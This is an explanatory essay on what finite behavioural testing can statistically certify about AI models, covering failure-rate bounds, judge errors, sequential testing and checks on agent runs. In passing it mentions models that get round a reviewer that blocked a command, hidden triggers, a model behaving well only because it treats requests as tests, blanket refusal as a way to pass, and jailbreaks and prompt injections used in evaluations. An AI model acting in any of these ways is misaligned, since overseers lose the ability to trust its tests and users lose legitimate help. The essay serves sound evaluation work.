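# What finite behavioural sampling can certify about the alignment of neural networks

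## What a sample-based certificate says

A neural network's behaviour comes from numerical weights, often billions of them, which training adjusts. Nobody can yet read the weights of a large network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, and list what it will do on every input. Developers and regulators therefore judge these models largely by running them on a finite number of inputs and inferring from the outputs how they behave in general. Often they hope to conclude that a model is aligned, meaning roughly that it acts as its developers and users intend.

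A sample-based certificate is a statement about a model, derived from tests, with a stated bound on the probability that the test procedure certifies wrongly. A benchmark score alone has no such bound. Whether a statement about alignment can have one, and how many tests that requires, depends on what the statement claims and how the tester gathered the evidence.

### The parts of a certificate

A developer might want to show that its assistant, which answers written requests from the public, gives dangerous instructions, such as a workable recipe for a bomb, on fewer than one request in 200. A tester draws 1,000 of last month's requests at random, runs the assistant once on each, and has a judge label every answer as a failure or not. The tester has decided beforehand to certify the assistant if the judge finds at most one failure.

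Suppose the assistant's true failure rate, p, is one in 200. It will fail five times in 1,000 requests on average, but in about 4% of such tests it will fail at most once. At higher failure rates, so few failures are even less likely. A tester who sees at most one failure can therefore certify that the assistant's failure rate is below 0.5% on requests drawn from last month's traffic, using a procedure whose probability of certifying wrongly, alpha, is at most 5%.

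The assistant may answer the same request differently on different occasions, because language models usually pick each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting it to zero does not remove all the variation; the way a provider batches requests together can still change an output, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. This randomness does not undermine a certificate, because the failure rate averages over the model's random choices as well as over the requests.

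The model must stay the same throughout, and the certificate must name the whole system. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two clinical assistants with identical weights. One answers a question about a drug interaction directly, while software around the other makes it first ask for the patient's history, medications and allergies. Tests of the weights alone cannot distinguish them. Anthropic found a similar effect in practice when the safety instructions that its claude.ai website adds to each conversation improved how its Claude Mythos 5.1 model handled harmful requests.

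The distribution gives the probability of each input. Here the test distribution is last month's traffic, which may differ from the deployment distribution (the inputs that arise in real use). Even with a fixed list of questions, the tester must choose which population the result describes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the listed questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. If a tester runs 50 prompts 20 times each, the 1,000 outputs give a good picture of those 50 prompts. As evidence about traffic in general, they are much closer to 50 tests than to 1,000, because the number of tests, n, counts only independent trials.

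Then there is the judge, which may be a person, a program or another language model. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) has two handy words for what one would like from it. A test is sound if every output that passes really meets the goal, and complete if it passes every output that does. Real judges are neither, and the two defects do different damage. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe a judge by its true positive rate (TPR), the chance that it flags a real failure, and its false positive rate (FPR), the chance that it flags a harmless answer. The share of answers that the judge flags is then, on average,

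FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p.

If the judge in the running example misses half of all real failures and never raises a false alarm, an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% appears to have a rate of 0.25%. It then gets its certificate about 29% of the time instead of 4%, far above the promised 5%. If instead the judge catches 90% of failures but flags 1% of harmless answers, a perfectly safe assistant gets about ten flags in 1,000 answers and almost never passes. Feng and colleagues propose having people label a small set of outputs, using those labels to estimate the judge's two error rates, and adjusting the pass mark to allow for both the errors and the uncertainty in the estimates.

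Finally, the certificate covers only the property it names. An assistant that refuses every request would pass any test for giving dangerous instructions, but it would also refuse legitimate requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of its models, therefore includes tests of whether the model refuses legitimate requests.

### The same parts, stated exactly

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines these parts precisely. An item is one raw test instance, such as a prompt. A task consists of a probability distribution over items and a judge that maps an item and the model's output to a result. Running a task means drawing an item, letting the model produce an output, and recording only what the judge returns. When the result is a number, such as 1 for failure and 0 for success, its average is the task risk. The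 running example has one task, and its risk is p.

A task family is the set of tasks that the claim is meant to cover, and a capability is any summary of how the model's results are distributed across that whole family. Suppose the assistant serves English and French speakers and the tester treats each group's traffic as a task. One summary is the risk profile, which is the pair of failure rates, and another is the worst-case risk, which is the larger of the two. Wu and colleagues' definition of "capability" covers both what a model can do and how likely it is to behave in some way. Evaluators usually use the word only for the first and, like the International Network, call tests of the second propensity evaluations.

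Their arithmetic example shows why we need to state the family of tasks. Suppose each pair of whole numbers (a, b) is a separate task, which the model fails if it gets a + b wrong. "The model can add" then most naturally means that the worst-case risk over infinitely many tasks is zero. If all the sums instead form a single task with some distribution over them, the same claim may mean only that the model is right on most sums of the sort people ask.

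An evaluation protocol consists of a rule for picking queries, which may involve chance and may respond to earlier answers, and a method for turning the results into an estimate. Write C(f) for the true capability of a model f and Ĉ for the estimate. The protocol (ε, δ)-evaluates the capability over a class of models if, for every model f in that class,

Pr(distance between Ĉ and C(f) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

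The tolerance ε is the largest allowed error in the estimate, and δ is the error probability, called alpha here. The guarantee must hold for every model in the class, so the tester may not assume that the model is typical or benign, and a single model on which the protocol usually fails is enough to break the guarantee. For an average over a known distribution, random sampling can meet this requirement with no assumption about how the model works inside.

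### What the error probability is about

Alpha is the procedure's error rate over many uses. It is not the probability that this particular assistant is unsafe, and the two can differ greatly.

Suppose 1,000 assistants take the test above. Bad ones have a failure rate of 0.5% and good ones a rate of 0.1%. The rule of at most one failure certifies about 4% of the bad assistants and 74% of the good ones. If 100 of the assistants are bad, it certifies about 4 bad ones and 662 good ones, so fewer than 1% of the certificates are wrong. If 900 are bad, it certifies about 36 bad ones and 74 good ones, so a third of the certificates are wrong. The procedure and its alpha are the same in both cases, so estimating the probability that a certified assistant is bad requires an estimate, made before testing, of how common bad assistants are, which the test does not provide.

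Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call the confusion of these two probabilities the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy. A confidence interval is a range computed from data by a procedure that captures the true value in a fixed share of repeated samples. That share is the confidence, which is 1 minus alpha in the running example. They illustrate the fallacy with a deliberately silly procedure that draws two independent observations from a continuous population. If the first is larger, the procedure reports that the population's mean lies somewhere among all the real numbers; otherwise, it reports an empty range. The procedure is right half the time, so it has 50% confidence, but once the data are in, anyone can see whether the report is right or wrong. Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s,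 denied that the confidence level is the probability that a particular interval contains the true value.

Training in statistics does not reliably prevent this mistake, and readers of safety reports are probably no better at avoiding it. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including statisticians and methodology teachers.

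Because alpha is a property of the procedure, it also changes when the tester departs from the plan. Suppose the developer draws a new batch of 1,000 requests after each rejection, up to a total of ten batches, and publishes the first pass. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.5% passes this procedure about 34% of the time, even though its chance of passing any single batch is still 4%.

Testing can also deny a certificate to a model that deserves one. Of the good assistants above, 26% fail to get a certificate, even though their failure rate is a fifth of the limit. Feng and colleagues treat certification as a hypothesis test whose starting assumption is that the model fails too often. False certification, which means passing a model that does fail too often, is the Type I error, and alpha bounds its probability. False rejection, which means turning away a model that meets the standard,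 is the Type II error. Alpha does not limit it, since a tester who rejects every model never certifies one wrongly. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence of danger, because there may have been too few tests.

### How the tester picks inputs and what the tester sees

Much safety testing searches for inputs that cause failures instead of sampling at random from a named distribution. OpenAI built the main safety benchmarks in the Astra report around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It also tested the model against attackers that read its replies and adjust their approach over several turns. If an attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n.

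Chosen queries are good at finding failures, and one failure is enough to refute the claim that a model never fails. But they do not by themselves yield a failure rate for ordinary use. On a set of curated attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads, the report gives Astra an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% across 15 attempts per scenario. That rate applies to a persistent attacker with a good list of attacks. For an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI piloted a method closer to the running example, estimating rates of unsafe behaviour on a production-like distribution of user conversations with identifying details removed. A tester can also combine the two approaches by favouring suspicious inputs but picking them at random with known probabilities, then reweighting the results.

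A tester with black-box access chooses inputs and sees only the outputs. White-box access also lets the tester read the weights or the internal activations (the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer). *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) treats passive sampling, adaptive querying and white-box probing as different problems with different limits. The certificates discussed here assume black-box access unless otherwise stated.

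### Five things "aligned" can mean

The Astra report calls the model better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, based on several quite different tests. One checks whether the model tries to get round an automatic reviewer that has just blocked its command. Another checks whether the model admits that its search tool is broken. Each test has its own distribution and definition of failure. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that every alignment claim state the level at which its evidence was gathered, from the bare model up to the deployed system. That is sound advice, but claims at the same level can still differ in logical form, which largely determines how well sampling can support them.

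**A certificate can state a failure rate under a named distribution.** A bakery might make this kind of claim by promising that fewer than one in a hundred of this month's loaves are underweight. The running example is another, as is Anthropic's August 2025 figure that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% (± 0.29%) of a set of requests that broke Anthropic's rules. Such a claim allows some failures and applies only to the named distribution.

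**Closeness to a structural property.** Suppose a postal tariff should never charge less for a heavier parcel. Showing a violation requires comparing two prices. The tariff is close to having this property if changing a small share of its entries would repair it. For the assistant, the property might be that translating a request from English into French never changes whether it refuses. Here the tolerance epsilon is a distance, measured as the share of inputs on which the assistant's behaviour would have to change for the rule to hold everywhere. A property tester is an algorithm that uses few queries and, with high probability, accepts functions with the property and rejects those far from it.

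**Sameness with another model.** When developers compress a model's weights to run it more cheaply, or when another company hosts it, they rely on the new version behaving like the original. The International Network warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. Carrying an old certificate over to the new version requires a claim that compares the two versions and states how large a difference would matter.

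A universal property is a claim about every case. "Only one combination opens this lock" is such a claim, and on a three-digit lock you can check it by trying all thousand combinations. No one can test every input to check that the assistant never gives dangerous instructions to anyone, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different strings of just twenty words. One of them might contain a trigger, an input feature that switches on behaviour not seen otherwise. OpenAI reports that Astra never attacked the decoy targets planted in one of its tests, but adds that this does not establish that it would respect every boundary in real use.

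**A claim about goals.** A cashier who has never taken money from the till may be honest, or may be deterred by a camera. Likewise, the assistant may refuse to explain bomb-making because it aims to prevent harm, or because it aims to pass tests and treats every request as a possible test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction between behavioural conformance and what it terms latent alignment. Under Wu and colleagues' definitions, a capability depends only on how results are distributed over the task family, so two models with identical results on every task in it have identical capabilities, even if their goals differ. A claim about goals is meant to distinguish between them.

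## Bounding how often a model misbehaves

Sampling supports claims about a model's failure rate on a specified distribution of inputs better than it supports any other claim about alignment. The mathematics is old and simple, and is the same as that used to estimate the defect rate in a batch of light bulbs, so most of the difficulty lies in meeting its assumptions.

### When every test comes out clean

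If an assistant's failure rate is p, each independent test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, so all n tests come out clean with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For a failure rate of 1% and 299 tests, that is just under 5%, so 299 clean tests certify a rate below 1% with an alpha of 5%. For other limits, the tester sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to alpha and solves for n. When p is small, the answer is about

n = ln(1/alpha) / p.

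At 95% confidence, ln(1/alpha) is almost exactly 3, so the upper bound after n clean tests is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 1,000 clean tests give an upper bound of about 0.3%. Certifying a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean tests, and certifying one below one in a million takes about 3 million. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence requires about 50% more tests, while lowering the bound tenfold requires ten times as many. To certify rates below about one in 100,000, testers usually need a more sophisticated method than plain sampling.

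The derivation does not depend on any property of the model, so a network with a trillion weights needs no more tests than one with a thousand, just as a pollster needs no larger sample for a large country than for a small one. For the same reason, the bound does not show how failures are distributed across requests. An assistant that always fails on 0.2% of requests gets the same certificate as one that fails one time in 500 on every request.

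### When some tests fail

In 1934 C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the standard method for samples that contain failures. If the tester saw k failures in n tests, the upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly alpha. That is the p that solves

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = alpha,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i tests fail. With no failures, this becomes the zero-failure bound. For 1,000 tests at 95% confidence it gives:

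| Failures in 1,000 tests | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% |

Published intervals are often a little wider because they also bound the rate from below, splitting alpha between the two ends. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) splits alpha even when no failures occur. With this split, certifying a rate below 1% takes 368 tests without a failure instead of 299.

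Requiring zero failures keeps the number of tests low but rejects many good models. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 requests has a tenth of the failure rate allowed by a 0.1% limit, yet it has only a 74% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure. If the tester plans 4,742 tests and allows one failure, alpha stays at 5% and the same assistant passes 92% of the time.

### What a clean sheet is worth as evidence

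The zero-failure bound identifies the failure rates that would make a test with no failures surprising, but not how far such a result should change anyone's opinion of the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the result under two hypotheses. Kaur, who works at the security vendor APIsec, mostly compares a model that fails at some worrying rate with one that fails half as often. Recalculation confirms the figures below.

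AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 0.5% chance of passing all of them, and a model that fails 0.5% of the time has a 7.4% chance. Passing every prompt is therefore about 14 times as likely for the second model. Someone who initially thought the two failure rates equally likely should, after seeing a model pass all 520 prompts, give the 1% rate a probability of about 7%.

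At lower failure rates, the same result of no observed failures is very weak evidence about which model was tested. Models that fail 0.1% and 0.05% of the time pass with probabilities of 59% and 77%, a ratio of only 1.3. A pass therefore lowers the probability that the model is the worse of the two from 50% to about 44%.

The zero-failure bound leads to the same conclusion, since 520 clean tests certify a rate below 0.57%, which excludes 1% but not 0.1%. But a certificate can rest on weaker evidence than its 95% confidence level suggests. The 299 clean tests that certify a rate below 1% are only 4.5 times likelier from a model that fails 0.5% of the time than from one that fails 1% of the time. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks that deploying the worse model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay. That regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 100, which takes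 915 clean tests. The ratio also depends heavily on which two failure rates are compared. If the alternative is a model that never fails, rather than one that fails 0.5% of the time, the 520 clean tests favour it over the 1% model by a factor of 186. Anyone who reports a likelihood ratio should therefore name both rates.

Kaur also asks whether passing every test is stronger evidence than a single failure. When the worrying rate is 0.1% and the better model fails half as often, one failure in 520 tests favours the worse model by a factor of 1.54, while no failures favours the better model by only 1.3. If the better model's rate stays at half the worrying rate, the two results are equally strong at a worrying rate of 0.133%, and above that passing every test is stronger evidence. This is correct but easy to misread, because once the worrying rate exceeds about 0.27%, a single failure no longer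 counts against the model. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 tests, so a single failure favours the better model by a factor of nearly 7.

A trial by a skilled attacker can provide much more evidence than a prompt from a fixed list. Suppose, as Kaur does, that an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then favours the acceptable model by a factor of 9, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts do when the two models' misbehaviour rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure favours the acceptable model by a factor of only 1.5. The tester therefore needs to know the attack's success rate on acceptable models as well as on dangerous ones. Measuring the rate on dangerous models requires a reference model that is known to be dangerous, and Kaur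 finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the rate.

### Related prompts and repeated outputs

An attacker who sends a hundred messages, each responding to the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. Benchmarks can have a milder, less obvious form of this problem because their writers often produce many prompts from a few templates. If the assistant handles one version of a request safely, it will probably handle the next safely too.

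Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how strongly results from the same template agree. Suppose a tester builds 1,000 prompts from 40 templates, with 25 versions of each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is then 3.4, so the 1,000 tests provide about as much information as 294 independent ones. If the tester sees no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% instead of 0.3%. Kaur warns that this correction is only a rough guide and recommends modelling the dependence directly. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates, gives a bound of about 0.6%.

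Both calculations need a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a test with no failures because such a test doesn't show whether failures cluster. The tester has to use a value from earlier models or assume the worst. Treating each template as a single test, which fails if any of its versions fails, requires no assumption about ρ, but 40 templates without a failure give an upper bound no tighter than 7.2%. Writing 1,000 templates and using each once is far better.

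Even careful developers can leave the unit of counting unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, which found four problem cases among 328 harmful prompts. Counting by prompt gives a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience.

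Larsen (2026) concludes in *The Instability of Safety* that one output per prompt is not enough for a reliable safety assessment. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through four small open models, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts produced different verdicts (refusal, partial help or full help) on different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single output agreed with the verdict from many samples 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, but only 90.3% at temperature one.

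That is true of a claim about a particular prompt, but for a failure rate across a distribution, the ideal design is one output from each of 1,000 fresh prompts, because a new prompt adds more information than another answer to an old one. The tester must also choose the right temperature. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's answers to one prompt, they saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

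Retries also increase the chance of a dangerous answer. If the assistant answers some prompt dangerously one time in ten, a user who sends that prompt 20 times has an 88% chance of getting a dangerous answer. Where users can retry freely, each trial should consist of a series of attempts.

### Stopping when the results look good

If a tester keeps testing until 299 tests in a row pass without a failure, an assistant that fails 1% of the time will eventually pass, after about 1,900 tests on average. A certificate based on that run would have an error probability of 100% rather than 5%.

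Many testers recompute a confidence interval as results arrive and stop once it looks narrow enough. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that an ordinary confidence interval's guarantee holds only if the number of tests is fixed in advance. They instead use a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after each test. With probability 1 − alpha, all of these intervals contain the true value, so the guarantee still holds if the tester stops after any test, for any reason.

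*CELEUS* (2026), a system for evaluating language models, builds such intervals from e-processes, which can be understood as bets. The tester starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis that the assistant fails at least 1% of the time. The odds are set so that the tester cannot expect to gain if the hypothesis is true. In that case, the chance that the dollar ever grows to 1/alpha dollars is at most alpha. For 95% confidence, alpha is 0.05, so the tester can check the balance after every test and certify the assistant only if the balance reaches 20 dollars.

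One simple way to bet uses a likelihood ratio. If the tester bets that the true rate is 0.1%, each clean test multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure cuts it to a tenth. The tester reaches 20 dollars after 332 clean tests, compared with 299 under a fixed plan. If one test fails, the tester needs 587 tests in all, compared with 473 under a fixed plan that allows one failure. Betting takes somewhat more tests, but it lets the tester stop early or carry on.

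Some anytime-valid methods give looser bounds when failures are rare. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a bound whose margin does not shrink when the failure rate is low, so after 1,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on that rate is still about 5.5%. CELEUS needed 54–62% fewer tests than rival methods to reach a target precision, because it picks informative questions and predicts the results of the others. But to generalize from its pool of questions to the wider population, it adds a margin that depends on the size of the pool. With 10,000 questions and half of a 5% alpha set aside for this step, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points, which is acceptable for a benchmark score but too large to certify a failure rate below 0.1%.

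Bayesian statisticians avoid the problem by calculating how probable each failure rate is, given the test results. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the data and the starting assumptions, so the reason for stopping does not matter. A tester who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely can conclude, after 1,000 clean tests, that the rate is below 0.3% with 95% probability. This is almost the same number as before, but it now describes this particular assistant and is only as reliable as the starting assumption. It does not limit how often the procedure will certify a bad model.

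### Using a test set more than once

A certificate requires the developer to finalise the model before the tester draws the prompts. If the model is then trained on those prompts, it may learn to handle them without improving on any others. No formula can correct for this, so the tester needs new prompts.

Choosing between versions also undermines the bound, though less obviously. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of an assistant, all of which fail 1% of the time, and gives each one 299 tests. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes every test. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides alpha by the number of versions. Each version must then pass 597 tests in a row, about twice as many as before. The required number rises slowly after that, and with a thousand versions each would need to pass only 986.

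This works if the developer lists the versions before looking at any results. More often, the developer sees what went wrong and writes the next version in response, so the test set gradually shapes the model. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) address this problem for guardrails, which are filters that block malicious requests. Their guardrail is a language model with written instructions, and a failure is an attack that it lets through.

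Their program rewrites the instructions across 20 rounds and can use a protected test set only through a procedure called Guess-and-Check. The procedure first computes an upper bound on missed attacks from the training data. If that bound is too high, it rejects the instructions without using the protected set. Otherwise, it computes the same bound on the protected set. If the training bound is higher, the procedure releases that bound and reveals only that the check succeeded. If not, it releases a rounded result and deducts from a limited budget. The search ends when the budget runs out.

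In 12 prompt-injection experiments, where attackers hide instructions in text that the model reads, this method always found guardrail instructions it could certify. Drawing up 20 candidates in advance and applying the Bonferroni correction succeeded in eight of the experiments. Every certified guardrail stayed within its limit on a separate test set. But the limits were loose, allowing 10% to 30% of attacks through at 90% confidence. Much stricter limits would need far larger test sets. Jawad and colleagues also note that the guarantee does not cover attackers who adapt to the guardrail.

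### When the judge makes mistakes

All these calculations count the failures the judge reports. If the judge misses 20% of real failures and never raises a false alarm, an assistant with failure rate p appears to have a rate of 0.8p. After 1,000 clean verdicts, the tester can say that 0.8p is below 0.3%, so p is below about 0.37%. Certifying a rate below 1% takes 373 clean verdicts instead of 299.

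That effect is modest if the tester knows the 20% figure exactly. Suppose instead that the tester estimates it from 50 real failures collected by people, and the judge catches 40 of them. If the tester divides alpha equally between the uncertainty in this estimate and in the main test, the judge's true catch rate could be as low as 66%, and the upper bound rises to about 0.56%.

Even 50 real failures may be hard to find, since 1,000 random answers from an assistant that fails 0.1% of the time will contain about one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the answers used to check the judge need not contain the same proportion of failures as the main test. A tester can therefore gather failures by attacking the assistant, or take them from a worse model. This requires the strong assumption that the judge catches these failures as reliably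 as the assistant's ordinary ones. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives a bound on a safety judge's error rate that holds only while the model under test, its settings and the distribution of prompts stay the same.

False alarms do more damage as real failures become rarer. Suppose an assistant fails once in 100,000 answers, and its judge catches 80% of failures but flags 1% of harmless answers. Among a million answers, the judge will flag about eight real failures and 10,000 harmless answers. The standard correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to Rogan and Gladen in 1978, estimates the true rate as

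(share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Correcting for false positives would not make this test precise enough. If people check 10,000 harmless answers to measure the false positive rate, their estimate will typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points, which is a hundred times the assistant's failure rate. The tester could not distinguish this assistant from one that never fails or from one that fails once in a thousand answers.

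Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when adding a judge's labels to a small set of human labels gives a more powerful test than the human labels alone. For rare failures near the certification limit, the condition is roughly that the judge must raise false alarms less often than the model fails. A judge with a false positive rate of 1% would weaken the test for certifying a limit of 0.1%. Their synthetic experiments use a limit of 25%, where a fairly good judge helps a lot, and they warn that their approximations may lose accuracy for rare failures.

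The simplest remedy is to have people recheck every answer that the judge flags. With 1,000 answers and a 1% false positive rate, that means reading about ten. Rechecking removes the false alarms, so the only remaining error is missed failures, which the tester can allow for by dividing by the catch rate as above. Some failures can be identified without a judge. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the boundaries of an assignment, counts the violations that a program can verify. It reports that count as a lower bound, alongside an estimate that adds the judge's flags. Because its judge flags too much, it also calculates a corrected rate, but uses this only to check how much judge error might matter.

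*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead assumes that the judge's error rates lie within known bounds. This makes estimates vary less when human labels are scarce, but adds a small bias. The bias is a problem for certification because it could put a model's estimated misbehaviour rate below the certified limit when the true rate is above it.

Human labels contain errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that checking a judge against human labels measures how often the judge agrees with the humans, not how often it is right. The tester can correct for this if they know how often the humans err and if, among answers with the same true label, the humans' errors are independent of the judge's. The second condition will often fail, because an answer whose harm is well hidden may fool both.

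### Certification systems for language models

A developer can sample ordinary requests from its logs, but for many risks there are no suitable logs, so somebody has to construct the distribution. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for doing so. One example tests whether a chatbot stays safe over a conversation. The tester supplies a network of harmful questions, with links between questions that have similar meanings. The program picks a question at random, moves twice to a random neighbour, and puts the three questions to the chatbot in turn. A judge checks each reply, and the conversation passes only if all three are safe.

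One run of the program counts as one trial. Replies within a conversation can influence each other, but separate runs must be independent, so Lumos requires that its tools carry nothing over from one run to the next. For instance, a language model acting as judge has to start a fresh session each time. After a set number of runs, Lumos computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of conversations that pass. The certificate covers conversations that this program would generate, with the probabilities it gives them. It does not show that real conversations resemble these, and it does not correct for the judge's errors.

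Chaudhary and colleagues also tested two models that answer questions about images, using simulated street scenes. One task asked whether a right turn was possible, and the correct answer was always yes. With 95% confidence, Qwen2-VL answered correctly between 78% and 88% of the time in clear weather, but only between 3% and 10% of the time in heavy rain. Llava's range fell from 89–96% to 50–62%. On a task about braking, however, both models did better in the rain. The turning certificates cover only the mistake of answering no when a turn is possible, so a model that always answered yes would get a perfect score. Qwen2-VL's reported score of 83.2% in clear weather cannot come from the stated 200 tests, though 208 correct answers out of 250 would produce both the score and the interval.

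A couple of hundred tests are enough to expose a bad model. They can show, for example, that Qwen2-VL fails at least 90% of the time in heavy rain. For an excellent model, they could at best certify a failure rate below about 1.5%.

Lumos can also work with *BEAVER* (2025), a program that uses a model's word probabilities, rather than a sampled answer, to calculate limits on the probability of a bad answer to a given prompt. The only statistical uncertainty left then comes from the choice of prompts. A prompt counts as risky when the calculated chance of a bad answer passes a set threshold. In one of BEAVER's tests, on 300 prompts designed to extract private information, at least 42% of such prompts were risky for each of five models, at 95% confidence.

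Chaudhary and colleagues combined the two systems to test whether small models would reveal private email addresses. They took ten prompts from a collection of emails from the energy company Enron and put randomly assembled jailbreaks, instructions meant to defeat a model's safety training, in front of each. The lower limit on Qwen3's chance of revealing an address averaged 24% across the ten resulting distributions. Each of the ten intervals has 95% confidence, but that does not guarantee the same confidence for their average. When the researchers sampled one answer per prompt in the ordinary way, the same model revealed the address between 1% and 6% of the time. They attribute the gap to the default settings for choosing words, which apply to the sampled answers but not to BEAVER's calculation. Certificates for the same weights and prompts can therefore differ greatly depending on how words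 are chosen.

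## Certifying behaviour over many steps

A judge can mark a chatbot's answers one at a time, but many AI models now work as agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions such as opening files, running commands and sending messages. Deleting a file is fine if the user has already approved it but may be disastrous otherwise, so the judge has to look at the order of events across the whole run. Statistical model checking treats each run as one test. The tester writes a requirement that every run either meets or breaks, checks many independent runs against it, and uses the number of failures to bound the probability that a run fails.

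### Turning a rule into a formula

Suppose a developer wants an agent that tidies folders to delete no file before the user approves, and cares about the first 50 steps of each run. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. Its "until" operator, U, joins two conditions: "A U B" is true of a run if B happens at some step and A holds at every step before it. With a limit of 50 steps, a run breaks the developer's rule exactly when this formula is true:

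(no approval) U≤50 (deletion).

The rule is the negation of that formula. A program can check it by reading the run's log from the start and stopping at the first approval or deletion. It passes the run if it finds an approval and fails it if it finds a deletion. If 50 steps go by, or the run ends, with neither, it passes the run.

As written, the rule allows every later deletion once any one file has been approved for deletion. The tester can close this loophole by applying the formula to each file separately and failing the run if any file was deleted before its own deletion was approved. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks rules of this kind on the logs of tool-using agents, tying each event to a particular object. Its checks are deterministic, so they avoid the errors of a language-model judge, but someone still has to decide which messages count as approval.

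Since an agent acts partly at random, the certificate has to be about a probability. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a logic called PCTL, in which P≥0.99[rule] means that a run obeys the rule with probability at least 99%. The failure rate p is the probability that a run breaks the rule, and the earlier arithmetic still applies, with whole runs in place of single answers. For the runs to be independent, the tester must reset the files, accounts and any stored memory before each one.

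### Choosing the number of runs

The approach goes back to Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002), who needed nothing from a system except the ability to generate sample runs. Two years later, Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, published a version that fixes the number of runs in advance. The tester picks a tolerance epsilon and an error probability alpha, carries out

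n ≥ ln(2/alpha) / (2 epsilon²)

runs, and reports the fraction that broke the rule. With probability at least 1 − alpha, that fraction is within epsilon of the true failure rate. For a tolerance of 0.01 and an alpha of 0.05, n is 18,445. This is the formula in the manual of PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking*, part of a widely used verification program. Hérault and colleagues used a looser inequality that asks for eight times as many runs.

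Lowering alpha from 5% to one in ten billion, the value that Hérault and colleagues used, takes only about 6.4 times as many runs, whereas a tolerance ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. As before, the number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the system. Hérault and colleagues tested a protocol for philosophers who share forks around a table, a standard puzzle about competing programs. An exact method ran out of memory at 30 philosophers. Sampling handled 100 because it stores at most one run at a time.

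For rare failures, however, the formula requires more runs than necessary because it allows for the worst case, in which half of all runs fail. If a tester sees no failures in 18,445 runs, the formula shows only that the failure rate is at most 1%. The zero-failure bound gives a limit of about 0.016% from the same runs, and would have certified 1% after 299 runs without a failure.

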